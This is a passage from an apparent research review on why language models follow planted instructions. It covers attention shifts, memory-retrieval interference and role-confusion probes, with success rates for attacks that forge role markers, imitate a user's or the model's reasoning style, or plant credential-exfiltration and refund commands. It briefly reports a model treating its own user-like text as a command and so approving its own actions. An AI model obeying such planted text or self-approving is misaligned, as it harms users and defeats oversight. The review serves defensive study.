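In *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026), researchers changed a model's internal activations to give it a false belief about a name in its prompt. The relevant heads still attended to the true name at least as strongly as before, but their output contained the false one. On an ordinary prompt, with no false belief added, the last few tokens before the reply made up about 6–8% of all attention to the true answer, yet in one of the models they accounted for most of the causal effect. The false belief did not come from planted text, so the experiment is not direct evidence about instruction injection, but it does show that attention weights can be misleading about what a head is doing.

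Information from the planted line can also reach the last token indirectly. An early layer may copy the line's meaning into the tokens that follow it, and a later layer may move it from those tokens to the last one. Attention from the last token to the planted line would then understate the line's influence.

The shift in attention could even result from the model's choice of task. If the early layers have already selected the planted task, later layers need to retrieve its details, so attention would move to the planted line after the selection. A model that detects the attack and warns the manager also has to attend to the planted line.

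Researchers can avoid these problems by changing the attention and watching what the model does. Shilov and colleagues left the model's weights unchanged and trained a small set of gates that scale how much each head attends to trusted and untrusted text. The strongest attack they tried on gpt-oss-20b came from attackers trained by reinforcement learning. It succeeded 97% of the time without the gates and 10% with them. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IterInject*, also found evidence that attention plays a causal role when they blocked attention to the planted text in Qwen3.5-27B.

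So planted instructions act partly through attention, but the particular shift in *Attention Tracker* may not be what causes attacks to succeed. Training selected the gates that worked best, and Shilov and colleagues report that instruction following depends on many heads and layers.

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) reports that coarse measures of attention did not explain when a model complied with a jailbreak. Removing the output of carefully chosen heads entirely did make the model comply less often, but adjusting the attention or output of important heads had weak and inconsistent effects.

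### Repeating an earlier tool call

A head's attention may also depend on parts of the conversation that the attacker didn't write. Zenity Labs' *0-click indirect prompt injection with tool use* studies Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, on 544 attacks adapted from InjecAgent. The researchers used attribution graphs, which estimate how strongly one internal feature affects another and, eventually, the next token. They checked the estimates by strengthening or reversing some of the features.

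In one partly successful attack, the graph led from the model's tool call back to the marker that had opened an earlier, legitimate tool call. The researchers suspected that the model was repeating a pattern from earlier in the conversation. Two features on the planted text also appeared in the graph. Strengthening them lowered the probability of a tool call from 76.2% to 38.1%, but reversing them also lowered it, to 45.7%. If these features had been driving the call, the two changes should have had opposite effects.

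Repetition cannot be the whole explanation, because all 544 prompts contained an earlier tool call and many of the attacks still failed. The planted text presumably also determined which tool the model called. But repetition could explain why the model was ready to call a tool at all. An attack that asks for another tool call benefits from resembling what the assistant has just done.

The format of the prompt greatly affected how often the attacks succeeded. In the first version, the tool's result was part of the assistant's message. Giving the result a separate role lowered the success rate for every tool, and also defining the tools in the standard format lowered the average to 7.5%. Small changes to the result also mattered. In one attack, adding a title field stopped the tool call and activated a feature that makes the model begin its reply with "I". When the researchers reversed that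 feature, the model made the call again.

Zenity Labs could not interpret many of the most influential features, and much of the effect passed through parts of the model that the graphs did not explain. Several findings also come from single prompts. The findings are useful mainly as examples of causes that measuring attention to two instructions would miss.

### Does similarity cause the shift?

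The distraction effect appears even when the planted instruction is unrelated to the user's, so similarity isn't necessary for it. It is still unclear whether similarity makes the effect stronger, because TopicAttack changed the subject, length and format of the planted text all at once.

The four-combination experiment with the removal firm and the caterer could test whether similarity works through attention. The researchers would record attention in all four combinations and see whether the model shifted more attention to the planted instruction in the matching pairs than in the mismatched ones. If it did, they could scale the attention in the matching pairs back to the level in the mismatched pairs and run the model again. The extra successes in the matching pairs should disappear if similarity works through attention. If they remain, the model must be using the resemblance in some other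 way.

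## Can following the wrong instruction be explained as a memory-retrieval error?

People sometimes say "the key to the cabinets are on the table", where the verb agrees with "cabinets" although the subject is "key". Researchers who study sentence processing explain this slip as a memory error: the speaker has to recall the subject to choose the verb's form, and retrieves a similar noun instead. An assistant that follows a stranger's instruction instead of its user's may be making the same kind of error. That would explain why similarity between the two instructions might matter. However, most of the evidence comes from studies of nouns, facts and word lists, and little of it involves two competing instructions.

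### Cue-based retrieval

People can keep only a few items in focus at once, so they often have to retrieve earlier words from memory to understand a new one. *Models of retrieval in sentence comprehension* (Nicenboim and Vasishth, 2017) describes the usual theory of this retrieval. In this theory, memory stores each word or phrase as a set of features, such as its meaning, its grammatical number and its role in the sentence. The current word supplies retrieval cues, which are features that the needed item should have. The reader matches these cues against all the stored items at the same time.

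The verb "are" supplies two cues, subject and plural. In "the key to the cabinet are", the word "key" matches the first cue and "cabinet" matches neither. In "the key to the cabinets are", each noun matches one cue, so readers sometimes retrieve "cabinets" and miss the mistake. They read the verb faster here than in the first example, where they notice the mistake. Similarity-based interference is the general name for retrieval problems that occur when several stored items match the same cues.

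Interference also occurs when the right item matches every cue. Nicenboim and Vasishth analysed German sentences in which a singular verb followed its subject and two other nouns. Readers took longer at the verb when all three nouns were singular than when the other two were plural. In one model of this effect, each cue has a fixed amount of activation that is split among all the items matching it. Extra matches leave less activation for the right item, and random noise sometimes means a wrong item is retrieved instead. In a second model, similarity changes only the chance of retrieving the right item, and the delay comes from correcting mistakes. The second model fitted the data better at first, but the two fitted equally well after the researchers modified the first. Both models predict more errors when more items share a cue.

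Retrieval cues can also be based on meaning. People find "the drawer with the knife cut the bread" more plausible than "the drawer with the handle cut the bread", because a knife can cut. If retrieval in a language model works similarly, the topic of a planted instruction could act as a cue, along with its grammar or format.

### The parallel with attention

Ryu and Lewis (2021), in *Accounting for Agreement Phenomena in Sentence Comprehension with Transformer Language Models*, pointed out that attention heads work much like cue-based memory retrieval. Timkey and Linzen (2023), in *A Language Model with Limited Memory Capacity Captures Interference*, explain that a head's query corresponds to the retrieval cues, the keys correspond to the stored features, and the attention weight measures how well they match. Psychologists choose the features in their models by hand, whereas a language model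 learns its own in training.

Ryu and Lewis found that certain heads in GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, spread their attention in the way the theory predicts. They measured interference by attention entropy, which is higher when a head divides its attention more evenly. A later version adjusts for the number of items. If a head gives shares p₁ to pₙ of its attention to n earlier items, the normalised entropy is

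H = −(Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ) / log₂ n

H is 0 when one item receives all the attention and 1 when every item receives the same amount.

Yoshida, Isono and colleagues (2025), in *If Attention Serves as a Cognitive Model of Human Memory Retrieval*, compared transformers' attention entropy with the reading times of 180 people for ten stories. People took longer over words where the entropy was higher, even after the researchers allowed for how predictable each word was. The parallel therefore captures something real about human reading, but only a small part of it. An increase of one standard deviation in entropy added 1.77 milliseconds to an average reading time of 335 milliseconds, or 2.91 milliseconds for a model whose attention worked on whole phrases.

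GPT-2 also differs from human memory in the number of retrievals, since its smallest version has 144 heads, which would mean 144 retrievals for every word. Timkey and Linzen therefore built a model with only one head and tested it on sentences like those about the drawer. A second noun drew attention away from the subject if it matched the verb in number or in meaning, and the two effects added up, as they do in people. The model's percentages were less similar to people's. With no matching second noun, people correctly rejected the sentence 75–90% of the time, but the subject received only 53–56% of the attention the two nouns received.

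In GPT-2, one specialised attention head showed interference from grammatical number but not meaning, and another showed the opposite. Similarly, one head might confuse a planted instruction with the user's because they share a topic, and another because they share a style. If so, we couldn't tell from any single head how similarly the model as a whole treats the two instructions.

### A worked example with one head

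The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. Suppose an assistant is about to reply to the office manager, and one attention head's query contains cues for a command, the office move and the user. The manager's request matches all three and has a scaled product, q·k/√d, of 4. The stranger's note scores 0 if it is plain prose, 2 if it is a command, 3 if it is a command about the move, and 4 if it also has whatever feature the head uses to recognise the user. The head attends only to the request and the note.

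Softmax turns these scores into shares of attention. The request has weight e⁴ ≈ 54.6 and an on-topic command has weight e³ ≈ 20.1, so the command receives 20.1/(54.6 + 20.1) ≈ 27% of the attention.

| Planted text | Score | Planted text's share | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prose | 0 | 2% | 0.13 |
| Command | 2 | 12% | 0.53 |
| On-topic command | 3 | 27% | 0.84 |
| On-topic command with the user cue | 4 | 50% | 1.00 |
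| Three on-topic commands | 3 each | 52% together | 0.91 |

The manager's request scores 4 every time, but its share falls from 98% to about half. Turning plain prose into a command adds twice as much to the note's score as the user cue does, but it raises the note's share by only 10 percentage points, compared with 23 for the cue. Under this account, a feature has a larger effect when the planted text already resembles a request in other ways. An experiment that adds one feature to an otherwise unconvincing note could therefore underestimate how much that feature matters in a convincing one.

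In the last row, each of the three commands gets about 17% of the attention, far less than the request's 48%, but together they get slightly more than the request. If all three specify the same action, their contributions to the head's output reinforce each other.

The example also shows that planted text has to match the cue, which is not quite the same as resembling the user's instruction. A blunt planted order might match the command cue better than a vague request from the manager. If the note scored 8, it would receive 98% of the attention, and the entropy would be 0.13, the same as for plain prose. Entropy measures how evenly attention is spread across the items, so it is low whenever one item receives most of the attention, even if it is the wrong one. An item's share of attention is also not the chance that the model will obey it, because a head blends what it retrieves and many other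 heads contribute to the reply.

### Finding an item and using its content

Dinh, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Retrieval in Transformers*, tested the parallel by changing the keys and values inside several open models. They started from the encoding specificity principle, which holds that people retrieve a memory better when the current cues overlap with the features they originally stored. They took pairs of prompts with the same number of tokens but different correct answers, and replaced some of one prompt's vectors with the other's.

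Replacing only the values made the models give the other prompt's answer 50–90% of the time, depending on the model. Replacing only the keys left the models answering their own prompt correctly about 30–40% of the time, and they didn't switch to the other answer. This is what the theory would predict if keys help the model find an item and values supply its content. Replacing both produced the other answer every time, but this result is less informative because the replacement gave the models nearly everything they could read from the other prompt.

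In a second experiment, the models continued passages from books they had memorised. Dinh and colleagues set the keys of important words, such as characters' names, to zero in a few heads, which removed the features these heads used to find those words. In most of the models, this damaged recall more than zeroing the keys of random words. Both experiments tested knowledge from training, not a choice between instructions, but they suggest that a planted note needs useful content as well as a good match.

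### Older values that displace newer ones

Proactive interference occurs when earlier information makes later information harder to recall. *Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025) adapted a standard test of it for language models. Each model read a stream of entries for 46 categories, such as tools and landforms. Each category received between 3 and 400 different values, mixed in with those of the other categories, and the model had to report the last value for each one.

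Accuracy fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of values. Many medium-sized models began with perfect scores and reached zero by 400 values, while the largest declined more slowly. At first, the wrong answers were mostly values that came just before the correct one. With more interference, they came from much earlier in the stream, and eventually some had never appeared in it.

The one-head example produces a similar curve. If the correct item scores 4 and each rival scores 3, the correct item's share is 73% with one rival, 48% with three and 21% with ten. Plotted against the logarithm of the number of rivals, the share follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly straight in the middle. But other processes could produce such a curve, and the number of matching items can't explain the results by itself, because the order of the entries also mattered. When Wang and Sun presented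 the updates in strict sequence instead of mixing them, accuracy stayed almost perfect up to a certain number and then collapsed.

To test whether longer streams are just harder to read, Wang and Sun kept the stream the same length and asked for the last values of fewer categories. Llama 4 Maverick was almost perfect with two categories but scored below 5% with all 46, so length alone doesn't explain the errors. But this control changed how many answers the model had to give, while the number of competing values for each answer stayed the same, so it doesn't show that similar entries do more harm than unrelated text of the same length.

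Telling the models to forget the earlier values hardly helped. With 100 values per category, the instruction improved accuracy by less than 10 percentage points, and the models tended to give values from just before the instruction. The models did much better with an invented exchange in which a user asked for the current values, an assistant answered, and the user began a new task with the remaining entries. Given this exchange, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well on 150 values as it normally did on 30 to 45.

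Wang and Sun took the idea from research on attacks, and the exchange closely resembles the invented reply in a fake completion. Their result suggests that a fake completion may also work by making the user's request seem finished and therefore compete less strongly. This remains a guess because the experiment included no planted instructions.

### First values and last values

Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, gave 39 models similar streams with up to 300 values in each category. They asked for either the first or the last value from the same stream. With three values, average accuracy was about 94% for both. With 300, it was 24.6% for the first value and 3% for the last. Every model scored better overall on first values than on last values.

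People usually show the opposite pattern in comparable tests, with new information disrupting the old more than the old disrupts the new. This is a good reason not to treat language models as having human memory. Chattaraj and Raj suggest that early tokens gain influence because every later token can attend to them, but they did not examine attention. The bias isn't inevitable, since Claude 4.5 Opus scored 178 for first values and 170 for last ones, out of a possible 188. Individual models' scores call for some caution because GPT-5 and o1 have the same published score for first values, even though their accuracy with 300 values was 38% and 100%, respectively.

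The wrong answers are more direct evidence for retrieval by cue. When the models failed to give a category's last value, they gave an earlier value from that category 56.1% of the time and a value from another category only 0.7% of the time, although the other 45 categories made up nearly the whole stream. In most of the remaining errors, they gave no value. The category name seems to have worked as a cue that selected the right group of values but couldn't identify the latest. The models may also have rejected values from other categories because they made no sense, as "hammer" would for a landform.

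Larger models had a clear advantage only for first values, where size explained 49% of the variation between models. For last values, size explained 6%, which was not statistically significant. Wang and Sun had found 26% for last values in a smaller set of models, so it is unclear how much scale helps a model select the latest of several similar items.

The advantage of early items might protect users, because an assistant normally reads its user's request before it opens a stranger's email. But in a long conversation, the current request comes after many older ones and would be at a disadvantage. The experiments also specified whether the model should report the first or the last item, whereas an assistant that reads a planted instruction has to work out which text to act on.

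### An instruction against a repeated pattern

*Do as I Say, Not as I Do* (Camassa and Shiller, 2026) came closer to instruction injection by giving models an instruction and then evidence against it. In one test, the user asked the model to answer every question with "USA". The researchers then added 1 to 50 questions already answered "EU" and let the model answer the next one. They tested 13 models, with 35 sets of questions at each of 12 lengths.

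Averaged over all lengths, the models followed instructions to give a fixed answer 27% of the time. Most fell to 50% or less within three turns, but Llama 3.3 70B still followed the instruction 95% of the time after 50. In tests with longer answers, such as translating into Russian after a series of French translations, the average was 43%. Follow-up tests on three models suggested that they did better because the answers varied. When the models had to write one of two words, they did about as badly as with fixed answers, even though they had to read the question to choose the word. They did much better when writing a few sentences of free text on a set topic.

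Interference could explain this, since identical replies all match in the same way, while varied ones share fewer features. But Camassa and Shiller suggest another explanation, that some attention heads copy repeated tokens. The model would then be continuing a pattern without confusing it with the instruction.

Other results are harder to explain as retrieval errors. Claude Opus 4.6 followed fixed-answer instructions 87% of the time when the required sentence agreed with its trained values or with the facts, such as "The earth is round", but only 6% of the time when the instructed and repeated sentences were swapped. The number and format of the turns were the same in both cases, so the model's preference for certain statements must have mattered. Hermes-4 70B, when allowed to reason first, sometimes concluded correctly that it should follow the instruction and then gave the repeated answer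 anyway, so in those cases the error came after it had retrieved the right instruction.

Reasoning did help overall. GPT-5.2 gave the instructed fixed answer 64% of the time with reasoning and either 10% or 17% without it (the paper reports both figures). In all these tests, however, the competing text was in the assistant's own turns and gave no orders, whereas a planted instruction is in a tool result and asks for something new.

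### How far the explanation reaches planted instructions

The theory makes several predictions about planted instructions. Researchers have tested some of them by putting two instructions in the same context, but they usually haven't isolated the relevant feature.

| Prediction | Closest evidence | Has anyone tested it with competing instructions? |
|---|---|---|
| Markers of the user's role make an attack more successful | Forged markup raised success rates even when the command stayed the same | Yes |
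| An on-topic instruction is more successful | NTBench and TopicAttack found higher success rates | Yes, but other features changed too |
| A second copy of the user's request protects it | Repeating the question cut the combined attack on GPT-4o from 96% to 9% | Yes, but the copy also came last |
| Several rivals do more harm than one | Repeated answers in Camassa and Shiller; earlier values in Wang and Sun | No, the rivals were replies or list entries |
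| Shared features add up | Nouns that match a verb in both number and meaning | No, the evidence comes from sentences |

In the one-head example, a second copy of the manager's request would reduce the on-topic note's share from 27% to 16%. The defence had a much larger effect on GPT-4o, which suggests that the position of the repeated question also mattered. Similarity alone doesn't explain the forged-markup results either, because on several models much of the advantage came from real reserved tokens rather than text that resembled them.

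Two further studies show that instructions can compete, but neither tested whether similarity matters. *TriggerBench* (2026) gave models a constraint to remember and later a message that should have reminded them of it. When that message also contained an explicit request, GPT-4o's score on one measure of remembering fell by up to 73 percentage points. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) found that models followed formatting instructions less often when they also had to solve maths problems, and solved fewer of the problems too. A more prominent reminder helped. In both studies, the models may have struggled to do two things at once, whether or not those things were similar. For the retrieval explanation to hold, a similar competing instruction must do more harm than an equally demanding but dissimilar one.

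The retrieval-error explanation also assumes that the model tried to retrieve the user's instruction and retrieved the wrong one. This fits cases where the planted task replaces the user's, which often seemed to happen when forged commands sharply reduced the number of user tasks Qwen-3 completed. It fits less well when an assistant writes the requested summary and also forwards the thread. That assistant has retrieved the manager's request correctly but mistakenly treats the stranger's line as a second legitimate task.

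Asking the assistant afterwards what the manager wanted would not settle which error it made. Memory researchers distinguish information that is available, meaning still stored, from information that a given cue makes accessible. A correct answer would show that the request was available, but not that it was accessible when the assistant acted, because the question is a strong new cue. *When Context Changes* (2026) applies this distinction to language models that fail to keep track of updated information, and calls the link to human memory a computational analogy, not a claim of a shared mechanism.

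A more specific test would use a tool result of fixed length and vary how many of its sentences are commands about the user's topic. Each command should ask for a different action, so that no single request is emphasized by repetition. If shared cues cause the errors, the assistant should neglect the user's request more often as the number of commands increases, and commands on another topic should have a smaller effect. If commands on another topic have just as large an effect, the extra demands explain the errors better than similarity of topic does.

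## Does the model take planted text for the user's own words?

An assistant that writes the manager's summary and also forwards the thread has accepted a stranger's line as a legitimate request. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell attribute this failure to the model mistaking who is speaking. They argue that a model infers the source of text mainly from how it sounds and much less from the role tag around it.

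In this account, the model treats planted text as an instruction because it resembles a user's writing, so similarity plays a larger part than in the attention and memory explanations. The experiments show convincingly that style changes a model's internal activations. The evidence that this change makes agents obey planted commands is weaker and comes mostly from one model.

### A probe that learns only from tags

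Real conversations are poor training data for a probe meant to detect roles. Text under user tags usually consists of questions and requests, so a probe could learn to recognise requests without using the tag. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell avoided this problem by using text that has no speaker. For each model, they took 250 passages of ordinary web text, each 1,024 tokens long, and wrapped a copy of every passage in each of five types of tag: system, user, the assistant's answer, tool result, and the private reasoning that some models write before they answer.

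The five copies contain the same words, so a probe can tell them apart only by how the tags change those words' activations. The researchers left out the tag tokens themselves. They also controlled for position, because some models always place their reasoning before the answer. They put random filler of varying length in the reasoning section and added matching filler at the start of the other copies.

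The probe gives each token a score for every role and uses softmax to turn the scores into probabilities. The probability for the user role is the token's Userness. Toolness, Systemness and Assistantness are the probabilities for the tool, system and assistant roles, and CoTness (from "chain of thought") is the probability for private reasoning. Each layer has a separate probe, and most of the published results come from the middle layers.

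The researchers accepted a probe only if it was accurate on new web text and also identified the roles in real conversations, which were not in its training data. A probe could pass the second check by responding to either tags or style, because the two agree in a normal conversation.

### Correct, missing and contradictory tags

The first test used a short conversation about growing tomatoes between a user and gpt-oss-20b. The researchers ran it through the model with its correct tags, with no tags, and with all of it under a single user tag. The table gives the average probability, in percent, that the probe assigned to each part's original role.

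| Original role | Correct tags | No tags | All under a user tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's messages | 74 | 75 | 82 |
| Model's reasoning | 85 | 83 | 85 |
| Assistant's answers | 96 | 92 | 92 |

Removing the tags made almost no difference. The reasoning still had 85% CoTness and only 2% Userness under the user tag. The probe had learned only the effects of tags, so it could respond to untagged text only if something else in the text affected the activations in a similar way. The researchers conclude that a role's tag and its style push the activations in the same direction, and that style has the stronger effect.

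They then repeated the test with 200 real conversations and four open-weight models. To imitate an instruction injection, they put each whole conversation under a tool tag. The results below are percentages for the parts that users wrote.

| Model | Userness, user tag | Userness, tool tag | Toolness, tool tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7 | 87.6 | 9.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2 | 85.2 | 10.1 |
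| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1 | 78.7 | 18.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6 | 75.7 | 19.5 |

Userness stayed between 76% and 88%. It would have fallen to about zero if the models had relied on the tag. The tag still lowered Userness by 3 to 12 percentage points and raised Toolness in every model.

An invented example shows how a probe can easily detect a tag in web text but be nearly unaffected by it here. Suppose there are three roles, a tag adds 3 to its own role's score, and a user's style adds 5 to the user score. Neutral text under a tool tag scores 3 for the tool and 0 for the others, which gives 91% Toolness. A user's message has almost 100% Userness under a user tag and 99% with no tag. Under a tool tag, its Userness is still 88%, because the tag adds the same 3 to the tool score as before while the style adds 5 to the user score.

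Planted commands in realistic attacks look less like user text than these figures suggest. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell tested 100 attacks that hid a command in a web page, and the commands averaged 51% Userness and 33% Toolness. The difference may arise because a single line surrounded by web code has less conversation around it than text in a full exchange under one tool tag.

Position in the input can also outweigh a tag. In gpt-oss-20b, text near the start of the input had close to 100% Systemness whoever had written it, and Systemness fell further into the input. When the researchers placed a correctly tagged system prompt 100 tokens into a scrambled conversation, its Systemness was about 5%. In a test of 160 prompts with conflicting system and user instructions, the ratio of Systemness to Userness predicted which instruction the model would follow with an AUROC of 0.74, compared with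 0.59 for the number of tokens.

The same confusion can apparently occur without an attacker. The extended write-up of *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* describes a known pattern in which Claude writes text that sounds like a user's command and later treats it as a real one. An agent that does this could approve its own actions.

### One command in 212 settings

To relate Userness to obedience, the researchers needed to vary how user-like a command seemed. If they reworded the command, the model might recognise one version as a familiar attack and miss another, so they kept the command fixed and wrote 212 templates to go around it. Of these, 73 stated the source of the text in plain words, 42 used the chat formats of other models, 67 used slight variations on such formats, and 30 gave no sign of the source.

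The agent's task was to summarise a Wikipedia page. The planted command told it to find a file of credentials and upload the contents to an outside address. The researchers averaged Userness over the command's tokens only, excluding the template's. Templates that attributed the command to the user made up 24% of the total but all of the top 5% by Userness. Stating that the command came from the user changed how the model represented the words that followed.

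They then ran 1,000 attempts, each with a randomly chosen template and one of ten pages. The attack succeeded in 2% of attempts in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% in the group with the highest, and the rate rose almost steadily in between. They measured Userness from the input before the model wrote anything, so the reply cannot have influenced the measurement.

Perhaps claiming to be the user works for some other reason, and high Userness is just a by-product. The researchers addressed this with a logistic regression that included both Userness and the role each template claimed:

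log-odds of success = −2.16 + 6.01 × Userness + c

The constant c is 0 for a template that claims to be the assistant, 0.84 for one that claims to be the user and −0.64 for one that claims to be a tool. For a template that claims to be the assistant, raising Userness from 0.2 to 0.5 raises the predicted success rate from 28% to 70%, so Userness predicts success even among templates that claim the same role. The claimed role also matters at a fixed Userness. At 0.2, the predicted success rate is 47% for a template that claims to be the user, compared with 28% for one that claims to be the assistant, so the probe does not capture everything that makes such a claim effective.

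The relationship is still a correlation across templates that the researchers chose. A familiar chat format may raise Userness and separate the command from the rest of the page, so that it looks like the latest message. Several of the templates with the lowest Userness presented the command as the contents of a tool call or result, which could lead a model to treat it as quoted text. Either difference could affect the attack's success even if the model doesn't mistake the command for the user's words.

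All 1,000 attempts also used gpt-oss-20b, which was unusually easy to attack. In a separate test with ordinary planted commands, it tried to upload the file in 26% of cases, while the other models tested tried in 0–2%. Userness may not predict an attack's success as well in a model that rarely obeys such commands.

### What counts as style?

A second experiment controlled the text more closely and imitated the model's private reasoning instead of a user's message. The attacker added a passage in that style, concluding that a harmful request was acceptable. The passage did not need a good argument, since absurd justifications succeeded about as often as plausible ones (60% compared with 63%).

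The researchers then had another model reword each passage to remove phrasing typical of the target's reasoning while keeping the argument. Average success fell from 61% to 10%. This is the paper's strongest evidence that style affects behaviour, because the researchers changed the style and tried to hold the argument constant. In gpt-oss-20b, CoTness also fell, from 79% to 29%.

The result may not carry over to planted user requests. The reasoning of these models had a distinctive clipped style that was easy to copy and remove, whereas users write in many ways. The write-up of *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* says that praise or swearing can make a command seem more user-like and more likely to succeed, but it gives no rates. It also says that the latest closed models mostly resist forged reasoning, apparently because they have learned to treat any text that sounds like reasoning as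 suspect, including their own reasoning.

"Style" also turned out to be several properties. The researchers removed them one at a time:

| What the rewording removed | CoTness (%) | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 79 | 61 |
| The most typical two-word phrase | 65 | 42 |
| The five most typical two-word phrases | 60 | 42 |
| "We" and "us" | 75 | 58 |
| Clipped sentence structure | 42 | 26 |
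| All of these features | 20 | 10 |

Sentence structure mattered most, and pronouns hardly mattered. Replacing one common phrase lowered success by 19 percentage points, but replacing four more made no further difference, even though CoTness fell a little. The absolute values in this table may be unreliable. The paper presents them as results for gpt-oss-20b, but the first and last success rates match the averages for all six models, and elsewhere it reports a success rate above 80% for gpt-oss-20b. The CoTness of the full rewording also differs, at 20% here and 29% in the main experiment.

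A person would not see some of the relevant features. The reasoning of gpt-oss-20b begins immediately after a tag, with no space. The token for "The" without a leading space raised CoTness strongly, while the ordinary token for "The" in the middle of a sentence did not. A person's judgement of whether two texts are similar in style is therefore only a rough guide to whether the model will assign them the same role.

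### Perceiving a role or memorising an attack

An assistant might refuse to forward the thread for either of two reasons. It might recognise that the request is in a tool result and so has no authority, which is role perception. Or it might recognise a request to send private emails to a stranger as something its training taught it to refuse, which is attack memorisation. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, who take this distinction from earlier work, point out that the two would lead to the same behaviour on a familiar attack but not on a new one. Role perception should protect the assistant whatever the wording, while memorisation should fail when an attacker finds a wording or a request that the training did not cover.

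Memorisation should also cause trouble for legitimate users. If an assistant refuses because forwarding private emails looks dangerous, it may refuse even when the manager wants the thread forwarded. An assistant that perceived roles could reject the stranger's request and carry out the manager's identical one.

The researchers conclude that current models rely on memorisation, mainly because models with near-perfect scores on fixed benchmarks still failed against human attackers who could revise their attempts. These attackers succeeded nearly every time against late-2025 models. This result is consistent with memorisation, but a model with imperfect role perception would also fail in this way, because a persistent attacker could keep improving the imitation until the model mistook it for the user's own words.

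Edelman and colleagues explain why training might not produce reliable role perception. A two-layer transformer could identify every role correctly by finding the most recent reserved marker and reading the role name after it. But in ordinary training conversations, style, formatting and markers all indicate the same role, so a model that relies on style makes almost no mistakes and has little pressure to learn this simple rule. In a small simulation of the training process, their model relied on content at first. When they trained it to ignore misleading content, it became more vulnerable to misleading structure. Like the copies of Qwen3.5-27B in their other test, it learned to resist only the kind of attack it had trained on, as expected under the memorisation account.

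They also tested planted requests that were unlikely to look like a known attack. They drew the user's tasks and the attacker's from the same pool of everyday jobs, such as adding a meeting to a calendar or forwarding an email from a particular sender. The attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, where the rate was 72.5%. The disguise included forged role markers as well as a user's style, so these rates do not measure the effect of style alone.

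gpt-oss-120b is a difficult case for the role-confusion account. User text under a tool tag kept 85% Userness in this model, more than in two of the other three probed models. Yet in the agent test, like every model except gpt-oss-20b, it almost never obeyed an ordinary planted command. The account can explain this if the model took the command for the user's and then recognised it as a known attack. But if obedience counts as evidence of role confusion and refusal as evidence of memorisation, no result can contradict the account. Testing it requires a separate way to tell whether the model recognised the attack.

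A better test would put the same harmless command, one that doesn't resemble a known attack, in a user message and in a tool result. A model that relied only on memorised patterns should respond the same way to both, while a model that distinguished between roles should follow the command only in the user message.

An informal 2026 experiment on 42 models compared the same instruction in a tool result and in the user's message. It recorded only the models' behaviour and has not been peer-reviewed. The user asked about the weather, and the planted instruction told the model to reply with a code word instead. Claude Opus 5 obeyed in none of six runs when the instruction was in the tool result and in all six when it came from the user. A memorised pattern in the words can't explain this difference, so the model must have used the role. Forged turn markers raised the rate for the tool result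 to as much as 83%, and it returned to zero when the experimenter deleted the markers but kept the words. Opus 5 seems able to tell the roles apart unless text imitates the boundary between them.

In the same experiment, 16 large models included the code word in 88.5% of runs when the planted instruction was to add it to the weather report. When the instruction was to give the code word instead of the report, the rate was 34.4% in a calm tone and 38.5% in a forceful one. Role confusion alone doesn't predict such a large gap, because a model that took the line for a new message from its user should normally accept a change of task too. The models may have treated the line as a minor request that they could grant without disrupting the user's task. The scoring could also account for part of the gap, since a run counted as a success if the code word appeared, and the first instruction required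 little more than that.

Wording mattered more when the requested action stayed the same. The planted text asked a support agent to issue an unjustified refund, and the experimenter tested each wording in 48 runs. A polite aside succeeded once, a calm note labelled as coming from the system succeeded 24 times, and a command that openly overrode the refund policy succeeded nine times. The labelled note's success fits the idea that models accept a claimed role, but the note was also more direct than the aside. Each model had only six runs in most conditions, some models noticed that they were being tested, and the experimenter found and corrected several scoring errors.

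### Four models and one kind of probe

The probes covered four open-weight models with about 20 to 120 billion parameters. Models from the same family can behave quite differently. In the informal experiment, the smallest Nemotron 3 model, one of the four, obeyed 94% of planted instructions, and the largest obeyed 34%. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) extended the method to two other open models but measured Systemness instead of Userness. Systemness separated successful attacks from harmless inputs with AUROCs of 0.82 and 0.80.

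Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell conclude that the boundary between roles "does not exist in latent space", meaning in the model's activations. Their results show that the boundary is weak along the directions in which tags shift the activations of neutral text, but the activations could still encode the true tag in another direction, which these linear probes would miss. A simple check would be to train a second classifier on users' messages, half of them under user tags and half under tool tags. If it could tell the two groups apart, the activations would still encode the tag.

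*Readable Before Actionable* (2026) reports a classifier that distinguished instructions from data with an AUROC of 0.92, even though the link between role and formatting was reversed between training and testing. A classifier that used only structural cues scored 0.51. So models may represent the difference between instructions and data more clearly than the role probes suggest.

Other probes have measured less than they seemed to. In *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026), probes on four open models identified source labels with 97.5–100% accuracy. Further controls on two of the models showed that the probes had not found a general representation of where text comes from. One of these controls kept the source the same and changed only the wording that attributed the text to it. A role probe could have a similar weakness, since it learns from one model's tags.

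Even if a measure of perceived role is accurate, the perceived role might have little effect on what the model does next. Russinovich (2026) found in *CounterSteer* that the role signal was causally linked to following planted instructions in one model but not in another.

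## Does the model fail to recognise the planted instruction, or recognise it and follow it anyway?

Suppose the office manager's assistant forwards the thread to the stranger. It may have mistaken the stranger's instruction for the manager's own request, or recognised that it came from an outsider and followed it anyway. The assistant's action is the same in both cases, so researchers have looked for the difference in models' activations and written reasoning. Both failures seem to occur, but the evidence is often insufficient to determine which one explains a particular attack.

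### Five signals on the same attacks

In October 2026, Gupta and Tembey compared five ways of reading a model's internal state. Both work for Operant AI, a security company, though none of the five methods is their own:

- Attention Tracker measures how far certain heads shift their attention from the user's task to the untrusted text.
- A role probe measures the Systemness of the untrusted text.
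- An exposure probe estimates whether the model has just read a planted instruction. It comes from Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*.
- PIShield is a linear probe on the last token of the prompt, trained to separate clean prompts from injected ones.
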